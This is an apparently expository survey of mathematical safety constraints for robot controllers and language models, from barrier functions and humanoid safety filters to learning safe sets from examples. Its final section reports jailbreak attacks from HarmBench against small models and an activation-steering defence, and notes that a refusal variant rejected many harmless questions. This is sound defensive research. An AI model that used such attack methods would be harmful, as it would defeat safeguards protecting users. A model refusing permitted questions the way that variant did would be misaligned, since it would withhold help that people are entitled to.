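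The tunnel results are less encouraging because the filter had to change the drone's action in 88% of the steps, and the ten state variables belong to a simplified model of the drone's path instead of its full dynamics. The computation needed for a reachable set grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by 32. Kochdumper and colleagues save time by computing reachable sets in advance for many small pieces of the state space, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension, not counting variables that don't affect the dynamics, such as a car's position on the road. The drone in the vertical plane needed 256 pieces.

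The guarantee also lasts only as long as the prediction, which is 0.5 to 3 seconds. To extend it, the designer has to make every plan end in a safe stop or provide a backup controller. A car can stop easily, but a humanoid robot that stops mid-stride may fall over.

Proving in advance that a trained controller will stay safe for an entire run is harder than correcting single actions. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) produces such proofs for decision-tree controllers. The program tracks boxes or zonotopes of reachable states and splits them wherever the tree switches to a different action. When it finds a possible failure, it retrains the controller from the states that led there.

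On MountainCar, a task with two state variables in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps. On CartPole, a task with four state variables in which a cart must balance a pole, retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7 out of 200. Some CartPole proofs stopped because the computer ran out of memory. High reward was a poor guide to safety. None of the CartPole controllers with nearly maximal reward could be proved safe for 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27.

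Controllers that take camera images as input add thousands of dimensions, which existing verification programs can't handle. Geng and colleagues train small controllers to imitate the image-based one, verify the small ones, and add a statistical bound on how much they differ from the original. This gives a guarantee with a stated level of confidence instead of a proof. Their three test problems, which include CartPole and a mountain car, are also small.

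### Storing the whole control law

Since the early 2000s, control engineers have tried a more ambitious kind of explicit description, called *explicit model predictive control*. In ordinary model predictive control, the controller finds the best sequence of the next N actions that respects all the limits, carries out the first one, and repeats this at every step. The explicit version solves the planning problem beforehand for every possible state and stores the answers.

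If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the answers have a simple form. The state space divides into polyhedral regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. A trolley that always goes as fast as safety allows has a control law of this kind. The largest safe value of a is the smallest of

1, 4 − v, d − v, d/2 − v + 1/2, d/3 − v + 1 and d/4 − v + 3/2.

Each of these six formulas applies in its own region. At 5 metres and a speed of 3, the fifth gives the smallest value, −1/3, as before.

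In general, each combination of limits that the best plan can reach may need its own region, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The table combines counts from *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Jiang, Oravec and colleagues, 2019), *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024), and *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025).

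| System | State variables | Steps planned | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle on a spring (Jiang) | 2 | 10 | 58 |
| One vehicle on a spring (Jiang) | 2 | 50 | 144 |
| Two linked vehicles (Jiang) | 4 | 10 | 2,244 |
| Three linked vehicles (Jiang) | 6 | 10 | 4,247 |
| Toy system (Pfrommer) | 2 | 10 | 261 |
| Ten random systems (Mihai) | 4 or 5 | 4 to 15 | 5,019 to 57,982 |

Mihai and colleagues describe the limits with a constrained zonotope, which makes the regions faster to compute. On their main example, their program took 17 seconds, while two established programs took 69 and 134. But a better search method doesn't reduce the number of regions, which depends on the control problem. Their program examined 1.23 million combinations of limits to find 7,819 regions. On the random systems, its first search sometimes missed many regions, up to 46% in one case, and a second procedure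 had to find the rest. Without the second procedure, the controller would have no stored action for some states.

Jiang and colleagues observe that for larger systems, solving each planning problem when it arises is often faster than looking up a stored answer. Good solvers need only milliseconds or microseconds. Their compromise stores 432 regions for small subproblems and coordinates the answers in each step, which gives slightly worse actions but works for hundreds of vehicles. The table of the best action for every state became too large, but in both cases the limits themselves remain a short, readable list of inequalities.

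### Control barrier functions

Most recent work on robots avoids computing an invariant set. Instead, the engineer proposes one, in the form of a *control barrier function* h, which is positive where the state is safe. The controller must keep h from falling too quickly:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance from a robot's hand to a shelf, and α is 2 per second. At 0.3 metres, the hand may approach the shelf at no more than 0.6 metres per second, and at 0.1 metres, at no more than 0.2. The hand can get ever closer to the shelf but never reaches it.

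If the robot's actions are joint speeds, this condition is a linear inequality. Say that turning the shoulder at one radian per second brings the hand closer by 0.5 metres per second, and turning the elbow at the same rate brings it closer by 0.3. At 0.3 metres from the shelf, the limit is then

0.5a₁ + 0.3a₂ ≤ 0.6.

The coefficients follow from the robot's geometry and current pose. Each additional joint adds one coefficient to the row, and each additional obstacle adds one row. To protect the whole body, the engineer chooses points all over it and writes one inequality for each point-obstacle pair. *Real-Time Whole-Body Safe Motion Generation for Multi-Segment Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots* (2026) does this for robots that bend like an elephant's trunk and have no separate joints.

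The method gives a guarantee only if every state in the proposed set has an action that satisfies the condition. Suppose the engineer proposes that the trolley's speed, in metres per second, never exceed half its distance from the wall in metres. At 8 metres and a speed of 4, the trolley is right at this limit. To stay within it, the trolley would have to slow down by 1.33 metres per second in the next second, which its brakes can't do, even though it could stop within 6 metres. A limit of a quarter of the distance always leaves a permitted action, but the trolley must then be at least 16 metres from the wall to travel at top speed.

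Kochdumper and colleagues make the same complaints in general terms. A suitable barrier function is often hard to find, especially with moving obstacles or limits on the motors, and it tends to exclude many safe states.

### A humanoid robot with hundreds of limits

Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, tried to protect every limb of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot among many obstacles. They represented its body with 19 spheres and its motion with one of two models. The first has 17 joints in the arms and waist, and the second adds three directions in which the whole robot can move. The actions are joint speeds.

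Each sphere on the robot must stay at least 5 centimetres from every obstacle, and 29 pairs of spheres must stay at least 1 centimetre apart. With 5 to 50 obstacles, this gives 124 to 979 limits. A limit takes effect only when its pair comes too close, and the two must then move apart at half a metre per second or more.

A quadratic program with this many limits is easy to solve if it has a solution. Often it has none, for one of three reasons:

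- A collision may be unavoidable, for instance when an obstacle moves towards a robot that other obstacles have hemmed in.
- The limits may contradict each other although a safe action exists. If a wrist is between two shelves and too close to both, one limit requires it to move up and the other requires it to move down. The robot could simply pull its arm out sideways.
- The required speed may be impossible in the current pose. A bent arm may be unable to move its hand away as fast as an extended one can.

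Chen and colleagues argue that no available theory can rule out such conflicts for a robot this complex. Earlier methods that guarantee a permitted action in every state mostly handle a single limit in at most five dimensions. One method that combined two limits took over 1,000 seconds on a four-dimensional problem.

Their *projected safe set algorithm* therefore loosens the limits when they conflict. It first finds the smallest relaxation, measured by the sum of squares, that leaves at least one action within the joints' speed limits, regardless of the task. It then picks the action closest to the proposed one under the relaxed limits. For the wrist between two shelves, the vertical speed u must satisfy u ≥ 0.5 and −u ≥ 0.5. The smallest relaxation lowers both requirements to zero, so the wrist stays at the same height but can still move sideways and out.

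Chen and colleagues compared the two-stage method with two alternatives in eight simulated tasks, with fixed or moving obstacles, for 2,000 steps each. One alternative passes on the uncorrected action whenever the limits conflict, which led to large violations and collisions. The other relaxes the limits and follows the task in a single optimisation, with a weight that sets the priority of safety. Like the two-stage method, it reduced violations, but with a poorly chosen weight the robot sacrificed safety to reach its goals. They tried 54 weights, and the best one differed from task to task. The two-stage method needs no such weight, and it matched the best trade-offs they found by tuning.

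Conflicts were more common when there were more obstacles, when the obstacles moved, and when the robot couldn't step away. The method that ignored conflicts often seemed to have fewer of them, but only because the simulated obstacles weren't solid and the robot's arms swung through them into open space, where few limits applied.

On the real robot, an operator wearing a headset steered the arms into a cabinet with a tight opening and deliberately made risky movements. The filter prevented collisions with the cabinet and between the arms, though it had to relax some limits. Chen and colleagues don't report how often it would fail over many trials. They acknowledge that once the algorithm relaxes a limit, nothing bounds the size of the violation, so the guarantee no longer holds.

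### Joints, conflicts and errors

The number of joints doesn't limit such filters. Testing an action against all 979 limits on 20 joint speeds takes fewer than 20,000 multiplications. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) solve the correction problem for a whole G1 humanoid more than 1,000 times a second.

The dimension of the state matters more, though indirectly, because it prevents engineers from computing an invariant set for the whole robot that accounts for all the limits. Instead, they write a separate limit for each pair of body part and obstacle, and nothing ensures that these limits are compatible. An exact invariant set would remove the conflict between the limits for the two shelves, since it would allow the arm to slide out, but it wouldn't help a robot that people have already surrounded.

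Morton and colleagues also relax conflicting limits, so they call their guarantees soft. As an example of where single-step limits fail, they describe a robot that has to walk under a bar at head height. It can bend backwards or crouch forwards, and these are separate modes, like passing a pole on the left or right.

Their experiments also show how errors in the model undermine a correct set of limits. In one simulation, a filter stopped the planned motion of a karate chop above a table, but the learned controller carrying out the plan overshot and hit the table. A second filter on the motor torques, which accounts for the robot's mass and momentum, prevented the collision.

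In another simulation, the robot had to lean over while keeping its centre of mass above its feet. A filter whose model ignored contact between the feet and the floor produced a motion that lifted the feet off the ground. When the simulation held the feet in place, the robot broke the limits. The limits were correct in both cases, but the robot didn't move as the filter's model predicted.

Perception matters most for *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions, because they can attempt many tasks in unfamiliar rooms where nobody has measured the obstacles in advance. *VLSA* (2025) adds a filter that encloses the robot's gripper and the nearby obstacles in ellipsoids and corrects the model's commands with a barrier function. The filter doesn't protect the rest of the arm. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action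 Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead builds the barrier conditions into the process that generates the actions.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Depth cameras map the occupied space, and a program uses this map to solve Poisson's equation for a function that is zero on the surfaces of obstacles and positive in the free space between them. The function depends only on a point's position in the room, so it can be computed on a three-dimensional grid however many joints the robot has. With 50 points per dimension, that grid has 125,000 points, compared with 780 billion for a grid over seven joint angles.

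The filter applies one limit to each of many sample points on the arm. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of the points to cover the surface between them. When the robot picks something up, the filter adds points around the object.

In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free trials from 23.1% to 91.2% and helped the robot complete more tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran it on a real seven-joint arm with people reaching into its workspace. Their proof assumes that the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is and that the joints follow the commanded speeds. The proof rules out collisions when these assumptions hold, so the collisions in the remaining 8.8% of trials must involve a violated assumption or a flaw in the implementation.

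In open space, a robot's safety depends mainly on how accurately it senses and moves. In a cabinet, it also depends on whether the robot can satisfy all its limits at once. An engineer can allow for sensing and movement errors by keeping the robot further from every obstacle, but this leaves less free space between obstacles and makes the limits conflict more often.

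## Learning the safe set from examples

Engineers can usually write down what counts as a collision, but considerate driving is harder to express as inequalities. People drive considerately every day, though, and a program can learn from recordings of them. Some data sets contain only safe behaviour, while others have a safe or unsafe label for each action.

The cart records in the earlier example include no run in which speed and turn add up to between 1.4 and 1.6. A cautious method sets the limit at 1.4, where the safe examples end. A method that fits a boundary between the safe and unsafe examples sets the limit near the middle of the gap, at about 1.5. If the true limit is 1.45, only the cautious method keeps the cart upright.

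### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

The cautious method permits the convex hull of the safe examples. If the true safe set is convex, the hull is an inner approximation that lies entirely within it. If the true safe set is not convex, the hull may contain unsafe actions. For example, if one demonstrator passed a pole on the left and another passed it on the right, the hull may include driving straight at the pole.

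*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by mixing policies instead of actions. To mix the two drivers' policies, the agent tosses a coin before the trip and then follows one driver's policy all the way, so it never hits the pole.

They describe each policy π by a list of features f(π), such as how much it speeds or tailgates over an average run. Each safety rule limits a weighted sum of these features, φ·f(π) ≤ ξ. A coin that picks policy π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise gives a mixture whose features are the weighted average, so

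φ·f(mixture) = λ φ·f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ·f(π₂) ≤ ξ.

Any policy whose features lie in the hull of the demonstrators' features is therefore safe, even if nobody demonstrated it. The program can identify these policies without being given the rules or the demonstrators' goals. The hull is the largest set that the demonstrations can justify, because any policy outside it would break some possible set of rules that every demonstrator obeys.

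The argument fails if the features omit something the rules depend on. If the only feature is the car's sideways position, driving straight at the pole has the same average position as the coin toss, so it lies in the hull. The rules also limit averages over a run, which is a much weaker guarantee than filtering every action. In Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment, for example, a policy counts as safe if it collides in fewer than 5% of steps and stays within some other limits.

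A more common approach is to infer a reward function from the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues give a small example of why this can be unsafe. Suppose an agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose each with equal probability. But under any reward function, always taking one of the two actions earns at least as much reward as the safe policy, so an agent that maximises the inferred reward may break the rule.

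In the driving experiment, a simulated car had to cross an intersection. The program built the hull from four features recording speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. With about 200 demonstrations, the program drove well, and every policy it found inside the hull was safe. It learned to go straight from drivers who only turned left or right, and it stayed safe when the other cars became more aggressive. A program that copied the best demonstration couldn't go straight and became unsafe among aggressive drivers. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car waited before the intersection.

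Adding features quickly increases the number of demonstrations needed. If every demonstrator does the best possible thing for some goal of their own, each demonstration reveals a corner of the true set. For a set with V corners, Lindner and colleagues prove that about

(V/δ) × ln(V/δ)

demonstrations are enough to keep the chance of missing the best safe policy for a new goal below δ. A box in four features has 16 corners, so for δ = 5% the formula gives about 1,840 demonstrations, far more than the 200 that sufficed in practice. For a box in 20 features it gives about 350 million. The program also uses Quickhull to turn the hull into a list of limits, which is impractical in high dimensions.

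### How much of the safe set the examples cover

Most recorded actions aren't at corners. Suppose the true safe set, like the walker's battery limit, is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the program has N safe examples x₁, …, x_N from it. György Elekes gave a short proof that limits how much of the ball their convex hull can cover.

Each example xᵢ defines a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the safe set to xᵢ. Every point p of the hull lies in at least one of these smaller balls. With the centre as the origin, if p were outside all of them, p·xᵢ would be less than p·p for every example. The dot product of p with any weighted average of the examples would then also be less than p·p. But p is itself such an average, so p·p would be less than p·p, which is impossible. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the safe set and so at most 1/2ⁿ of its volume. Together,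 the N smaller balls cover at most N/2ⁿ of the safe set's volume.

With a million examples, the hull covers less than a billionth of the safe set for 50 controls and less than 10⁻²⁴ of it for 100. If new safe actions are spread evenly over the ball, the filter will reject practically all of them. In *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, Bárány and Füredi prove a stronger bound for large n. If the number of examples is nᵃ, their hull covers less than

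(2ae × ln n / n)^(n/2)

of the ball, where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 controls and a million examples, a is 2 and the formula gives about 10⁻⁵⁶².

Volume overstates the loss for an agent that optimises, as with the spending box. Ball's cap-counting argument for facets also applies to corners. For any choice of N examples with n controls, the hull extends at most √(2 ln N/n) of the way to the edge of the ball in some direction. With a million examples, this limit is 53% for 100 controls and 17% for 1,000. An agent whose reward grows in that direction loses much of that reward, but far less than the volume suggests.

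The polytopes with relatively few corners that Gorodzha and colleagues found don't help here because their corners lie outside the ball, where there are no safe examples. If all the corners are inside the ball, the number of corners needed for a fixed volume error is exponential in n log n.

Examples at the extremes are more informative if the set has corners. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid prove that when n is large, the convex hull of about 1.213ⁿ randomly chosen corners of an n-dimensional cube covers nearly all of the cube. For 100 controls, that is about 240 million of the cube's 10³⁰ corners. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), a ball needs roughly n^(n/2) random points, or 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 controls.

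Real data are not spread evenly over a ball, so their structure might help. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun tested this on images in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They ran the images through a trained neural network, kept 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 output features, and counted how many new images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
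|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

This pattern comes from images rather than actions, but it suggests that a hull can be useful in about ten dimensions and rarely in thirty. Using twenty times as many training images made little difference. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that classifying images requires significant extrapolation beyond the hull, even with 64 features.

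Balestriero and colleagues point out that neural networks classify images outside the hull very well. A learned model may therefore correctly predict that an action outside the hull is safe, but the proof that mixtures of safe examples are safe doesn't apply to that action.

### Fitting limits to labelled examples

If some examples are labelled unsafe, a program can fit a polytope between the two groups. Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, fix the number of limits K in advance and let the program adjust them. Limit k gives an action the score

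sₖ(a) = rₖ·a − βₖ,

and the polytope contains the actions for which no score is above zero. With the safe examples on the inside, training minimises

the sum over safe examples of max(0, 1 + s₁(a)) + … + max(0, 1 + s_K(a))
+ the sum over unsafe examples of max(0, 1 − the highest score of a)
+ λ × the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the limits.

A safe action must satisfy every limit, so each limit adds its own penalty, whereas an unsafe action only has to break one. Suppose one of the cart's limits has the score 10(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5). The safe action (0.8, 0.5) scores −2 and adds no penalty. The safe action (0.8, 0.65) scores −0.5, which is on the right side of the limit but too close to it, so it adds a penalty of 0.5. The last term keeps the coefficients small. Without it, multiplying all the coefficients by a large number could remove such penalties.

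The program processes one example at a time. If a safe example is outside a limit or too close to it, the program moves that limit outward. If an unsafe example isn't clearly outside at least one limit, the program moves the limit with the highest score towards excluding it. Each step takes about Kn multiplications, and the program never lists corners or facets.

This makes training fast even in very high dimensions. On 1.1 million web addresses with 2.3 million features each, the program learned to recognise malicious addresses in three minutes, with an error rate of 1.32%. A standard nonlinear method hadn't finished after two weeks. K was between 10 and 100 in these experiments. For better accuracy, Kantchelian and colleagues fitted one polytope around each class and compared their scores, so the region the program accepts doesn't have to be a polytope.

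The problem is non-convex because the limit that should exclude each unsafe example depends on the limits themselves. The program can get stuck on a solution in which a few limits exclude all the unsafe examples. To prevent this, Kantchelian and colleagues make it spread the examples more evenly among the limits, which reduced the error on one set of news articles from 3.69% to 2.82%.

Unlike the hull, the fitted polytope may permit unsafe actions, even if the true safe set is convex and every label is correct. Kantchelian and colleagues prove only a statistical bound on the error rate. One of its terms is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a million examples and 99% confidence, this term alone is 0.16%, so the bound can't guarantee an error rate below about one in 600. The bound also applies only to actions drawn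 in the same way as the training examples, and an optimising agent doesn't choose its actions that way.

### How many labelled examples and how much computation

The number of labelled examples needed is manageable if the true set has few limits. Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning convex polytopes with margin*, measure the flexibility of polytopes with t limits in n dimensions by their *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that such polytopes can separate into safe and unsafe in every possible way. The VC dimension is at most 2(n + 1)t × log(3t). A polytope with 40 limits on 20 controls that fits tens of millions of random examples perfectly will, with high probability, misclassify at most 1% of new ones. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to both n and t, not exponentially.

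If the number of limits is unbounded, no such guarantee can hold for every distribution of examples, even in two dimensions. When all the examples lie on a circle, any group of them can be enclosed in a convex set that excludes the rest, so knowing the labels of some doesn't help predict the labels of the others. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a result by Rademacher and Goyal that learning general convex sets takes exponentially many examples, even when the examples are spread uniformly over a ball or cube.

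Finding the limits is harder than collecting the examples. A linear program can find a single limit that separates two groups of points, if one exists. Gottlieb and colleagues noted that finding it in strongly polynomial time was equivalent to solving linear programs in general in strongly polynomial time, so the algorithm of November 2026 does both. But Megiddo proved in 1988 that with two limits, even deciding whether a perfect fit exists is NP-complete. Khot and Saket proved that, unless NP = RP, no efficient method that must output a polytope with a constant number of limits can reliably learn a set with two limits even slightly better than guessing. Klivans and Sherstov showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that sets with more limits (any fixed power of n) are intractable to learn whatever form the answer takes.

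Using a separate limit for every unsafe example makes it easy to find a polytope that fits, but the polytope can have so many limits that the bound on its error becomes useless. Gottlieb and colleagues prove that finding a polytope with few limits is hard. They show that a fast method for doing so would also give a fast way to colour a network with as few colours as possible, which is already known to be hard.

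Suppose that, in the records, doing nothing is safe, running any one motor alone at full power is unsafe, and running both motors in certain pairs at half power is safe. The half-power action for a pair is the midpoint of the two motors' full-power actions, so a limit that excluded both full-power actions would wrongly exclude the midpoint too. The full-power actions of paired motors must therefore be excluded by different limits. With three motors, of which only the first two form a pair, the limits a₁ + a₃ ≤ ¾ and a₂ ≤ ¾ are enough. In general, the smallest number of limits equals the smallest number of colours needed to colour the motors so that paired motors have different colours. Even approximating that number well is NP-hard.

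### What a margin or a simpler structure buys

Learning is easier if the examples are far from the boundary. If all actions lie in a ball of radius 1, a *margin* of γ means that every safe example is at least γ inside every limit, and every unsafe one is at least γ outside some limit. The n + 1 in the bound on the VC dimension then becomes (2/γ + 1)². For γ = 0.1 this is 441, so the margin reduces the number of examples needed only if there are more than 440 controls. With 100,000 controls, it divides the bound by about 227.

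A margin also permits a simpler search, which Gottlieb and colleagues carry out as follows:

1. Map the examples at random into fewer dimensions, on the order of log N/γ², which changes their distances from the limits only slightly.
2. Make a list of candidate limits that covers all directions finely enough.
3. Choose the candidate that keeps every safe example and excludes the most unsafe ones, remove the unsafe examples it excludes, and repeat.

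At least one of the t true limits excludes at least 1/t of the remaining unsafe examples, so about t log N rounds are enough. For a fixed margin γ, the running time is polynomial in N, but the exponent is at least on the order of 1/γ². With γ = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, so even N = 1,000 gives roughly 10³⁰⁰ steps. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore tested a shortcut that tries 10,000 random directions in each round. In 2 to 20 dimensions, it needed at most about three times as many limits as the true polytope had.

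The margin is an assumption about the data, and an optimising agent tends to violate it by working close to the limit. The designer can exclude the uncertain strip near each fitted limit by moving the limit inwards, but this also excludes some safe actions.

Knowing the shape of the safe set helps more than adding a margin. If an engineer knows that the set is an upright box in 100 controls, the program can permit the range between the lowest and highest value recorded for each control. With 10,000 safe examples spread evenly over the box, the permitted region covers 98% of its volume on average, whereas the hull of the same examples covers almost none of it. If the engineer is wrong about the shape, the permitted actions are no longer guaranteed to be safe. For the cart, this method would permit nearly full speed together with a nearly full turn.

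Low-dimensional data also reduce the number of examples needed, but only if the data lie in a flat region. If a hundred joints always move in four fixed combinations, the number needed depends on four dimensions rather than a hundred. Balestriero and colleagues show that a curved path gives no such advantage, because the hull fills in the space between its bends. In their simulations, the number of examples needed for points along a single winding curve grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve spanned.

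Features can reduce the dimension of the problem, but someone has to choose them. Lindner and colleagues used only four of the nine features in their driving simulator, because learning that the other five were harmless would have taken a larger and more varied set of demonstrations. Each of the four records one kind of bad event, so whoever chose them had already written most of the specification. The program only had to learn how often each event was acceptable.

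## Polytopes for language models, over tokens and over internal activations

A language model writes text one *token* at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and the model picks each one from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 100,000. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes this as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token to the text gives the new state. A special token ends the text.

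A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 options at each step, but there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A safe set for whole texts is a subset of these.

### Explicit sets of strings

Token numbers are only labels. If "cat" is token 400 and "dog" is token 600, token 500 may be "although". Each token can instead have its own coordinate, set to 1 if that token is chosen and 0 otherwise. The tokens are then the corners of a simplex with 100,000 coordinates, and the midpoint between "cat" and "dog" is a 50% chance of each word. Likewise, a mixture of two texts is a probability of producing each one, not a third text. Convexity therefore applies to the model's probabilities but not to the text it writes.

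Some limits on these probabilities can be written as a single linear inequality. For example, "at most one text in a thousand may be harmful" means that the probabilities of all harmful texts add up to at most 0.001. This inequality has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, a 1 for each harmful text and a 0 for each harmless one, so writing it down requires judging every text.

A program can easily forbid tokens by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest, which is the truncation method from the section on correcting actions. The scaling factor was hard to compute for a robot's torques, but here it takes one sum over the vocabulary. Forbidding a word is harder, because a model that can't use the token "refund" can still write "re" followed by "fund". The program has to track the characters written so far and block any token that would complete the word.

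A *grammar* goes further and defines which strings are well formed, such as valid computer code or a date in a fixed format. The program then has to avoid dead ends, much as the trolley has to leave room to brake. Suppose every opened bracket must be closed, each closing bracket takes one token, and the text may have at most 1,000 tokens. With ten tokens left and ten brackets open, the only safe action is to close one. Opening another would break no rule yet, but it would leave too few tokens to close them all.

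The simplest such rules need only a fixed number of memory states. A table that lists the permitted tokens for each of 1,000 states takes 12.5 megabytes. Merging two such rule sets can require a state for every pair of original states, up to a million if each set has 1,000. Checking whether one set permits everything the other does is still fast. No program can perform that check for every pair of grammars with unlimited nesting.

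All these rules concern spelling and form, but harm depends on meaning, and the same meaning can be expressed in many ways. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *Barrier Steering* that keyword filters fail when someone rephrases the text. The same words can also be safe in one context and harmful in another. "Heat the mixture slowly and don't let it touch the sides" could come from a recipe for custard or for an explosive. Even a small edit can reverse the meaning, since deleting "Never" from "Never mix bleach with ammonia" turns a warning into dangerous advice. The nearest safe text, measured by the number of words changed, may therefore have nothing to do with what the user wanted.

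### From texts to activations

Each token passes through the model's layers in sequence. After each layer, the token is represented by a list of numbers, its *activation vector*, which also reflects the preceding text. This vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B, and 1,536 in Qwen2-1.5B. Activation vectors can be added, averaged and compared, so linear inequalities are meaningful in the space they occupy, called the *representation space*.

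Polytopes over activations might also express rules about meaning. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept such as violence corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the more violent a text is, the further its activation lies along that direction. A limit on violence would then be a flat boundary across that direction.

But mixing two activations still does not mix the two texts that produced them. At the 16-bit precision that Chen and colleagues use, 4,096 numbers have about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible combinations of values, while there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, so at most about one combination in 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ can come from such a text. A polytope drawn around the activations of safe texts consists almost entirely of points that no text produces.

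Chen and colleagues motivate their polytope with Lindner and colleagues' proof that mixtures of safe policies are safe. That proof concerns averages over many runs, with a policy chosen at random for each run. Chen and colleagues' method applies its limits to the activation of a single text, for which no such argument is available, so the earlier proof doesn't guarantee safety here.

### The Safety Polytope

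Lindner and colleagues computed their convex hull with Quickhull, but in 4,096 dimensions its worst-case running time grows like the 2,048th power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples could take about 10⁶¹⁴⁴ steps. Chen and colleagues therefore used the Convex Polytope Machine to fit a fixed number of limits to labelled examples.

They add a *concept encoder* in front of the polytope, because one direction in the activations often responds to several unrelated concepts. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, producing 16,384 features, and sets every negative feature to zero. A penalty in training keeps most features near zero, so that each text activates only a few. If f(h) is the list of features for the activation h, the safe set consists of all h with

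φₖ·f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every facet k,

where training chooses the coefficients φₖ, the thresholds ξₖ and the encoder together.

This set is a polytope in the features but generally not in the activations. Suppose the activation is a single number h, and the encoder produces two features, max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0). Their sum is |h|. Requiring the sum to be at least 1 is a linear constraint on the features, but it permits two separate ranges of activations, h ≤ −1 and h ≥ 1. Finding the nearest safe activation is therefore not a convex problem.

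If the activation at layer 20 violates a limit, the method looks for a nearby activation that violates none, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes. The program searches by taking 100 gradient steps to reduce the sum of this distance and penalties for violated limits, so the result may still lie outside the polytope. The remaining layers then compute the next token from the corrected activation.

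For training, Chen and colleagues ran 80% of the attack strings from the three methods most effective against each model in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and methods for tricking models into answering them. They labelled the activation of every token in a harmful response unsafe, even tokens such as "the". They then tested nine attack methods on three small models, Llama2-7B (released in July 2023), Qwen2-1.5B (June 2024) and Ministral-8B (October 2024), all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The exam score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

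| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after | Exam score before | Exam score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7 | 52.7 |

The average for Qwen2 comes mostly from one of the nine attacks, which adapts its prompts to the model it attacks and succeeds every time with or without the polytope. The polytope reduces the average success rate of the other eight to 0.8%.

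Ministral, one of the larger models, needed the concept encoder. In this experiment, a polytope built directly in its 4,096-dimensional activation space gave no protection. Seven attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time on average, slightly more often than with no defence. With the encoder, they succeeded 1.7% of the time. The encoder made no clear difference on Qwen2, which has fewer dimensions.

The success rate of attacks on Llama2 fell below 0.1% with only 20 facets, and the other two models stopped improving at about 30. Chen and colleagues observed that many facets stay inactive during training, and they suggest that the training objective may not make full use of the available facets. They also classified the texts in BeaverTails, a data set of 330,000 sentences labeled for 14 categories of harm. On the whole data set, a single facet classified 79.5% to 81.2% of texts correctly, depending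 on the model, and adding facets raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. More facets helped much more for misinformation, raising accuracy on Llama2 from 55% to 75.5%.

Some facets specialised in particular categories, although training didn't use the category labels. One responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Chen and colleagues identified these specialisms by masking words in the text and measuring which facets reacted, because the coefficients don't show what a facet responds to.

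### What the attack figures measure

An attack counts as failed whether the model refuses or writes nonsense, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model gave a sensible safe answer. Chen and colleagues report that under many attacks their steering can make the output incoherent, especially with Ministral, possibly because no text would produce the corrected activation. Incoherent output is still safer than compliance with the attack.

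Chen and colleagues also tested an alternative to steering, in which the model wrote "Sorry" whenever an activation fell outside the polytope. Ministral's exam score then dropped from 63.4 to 28.5, so the polytope seems to flag many harmless questions. Steering probably preserves the score only because it changes the activations for those questions too little to affect the answers.

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network classifier, with as many parameters as the polytope, on the same activations and steered with it instead. The network classified more accurately than the polytope (97.3% against 91.2% on Llama2) but defended much worse. One attack that searches for effective strings of characters succeeded 27.1% of the time against the network and 0.4% against the polytope. They conclude that the polytope's geometry matters. But the two models also had different training objectives,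 and the polytope's included a margin around the boundary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shape.

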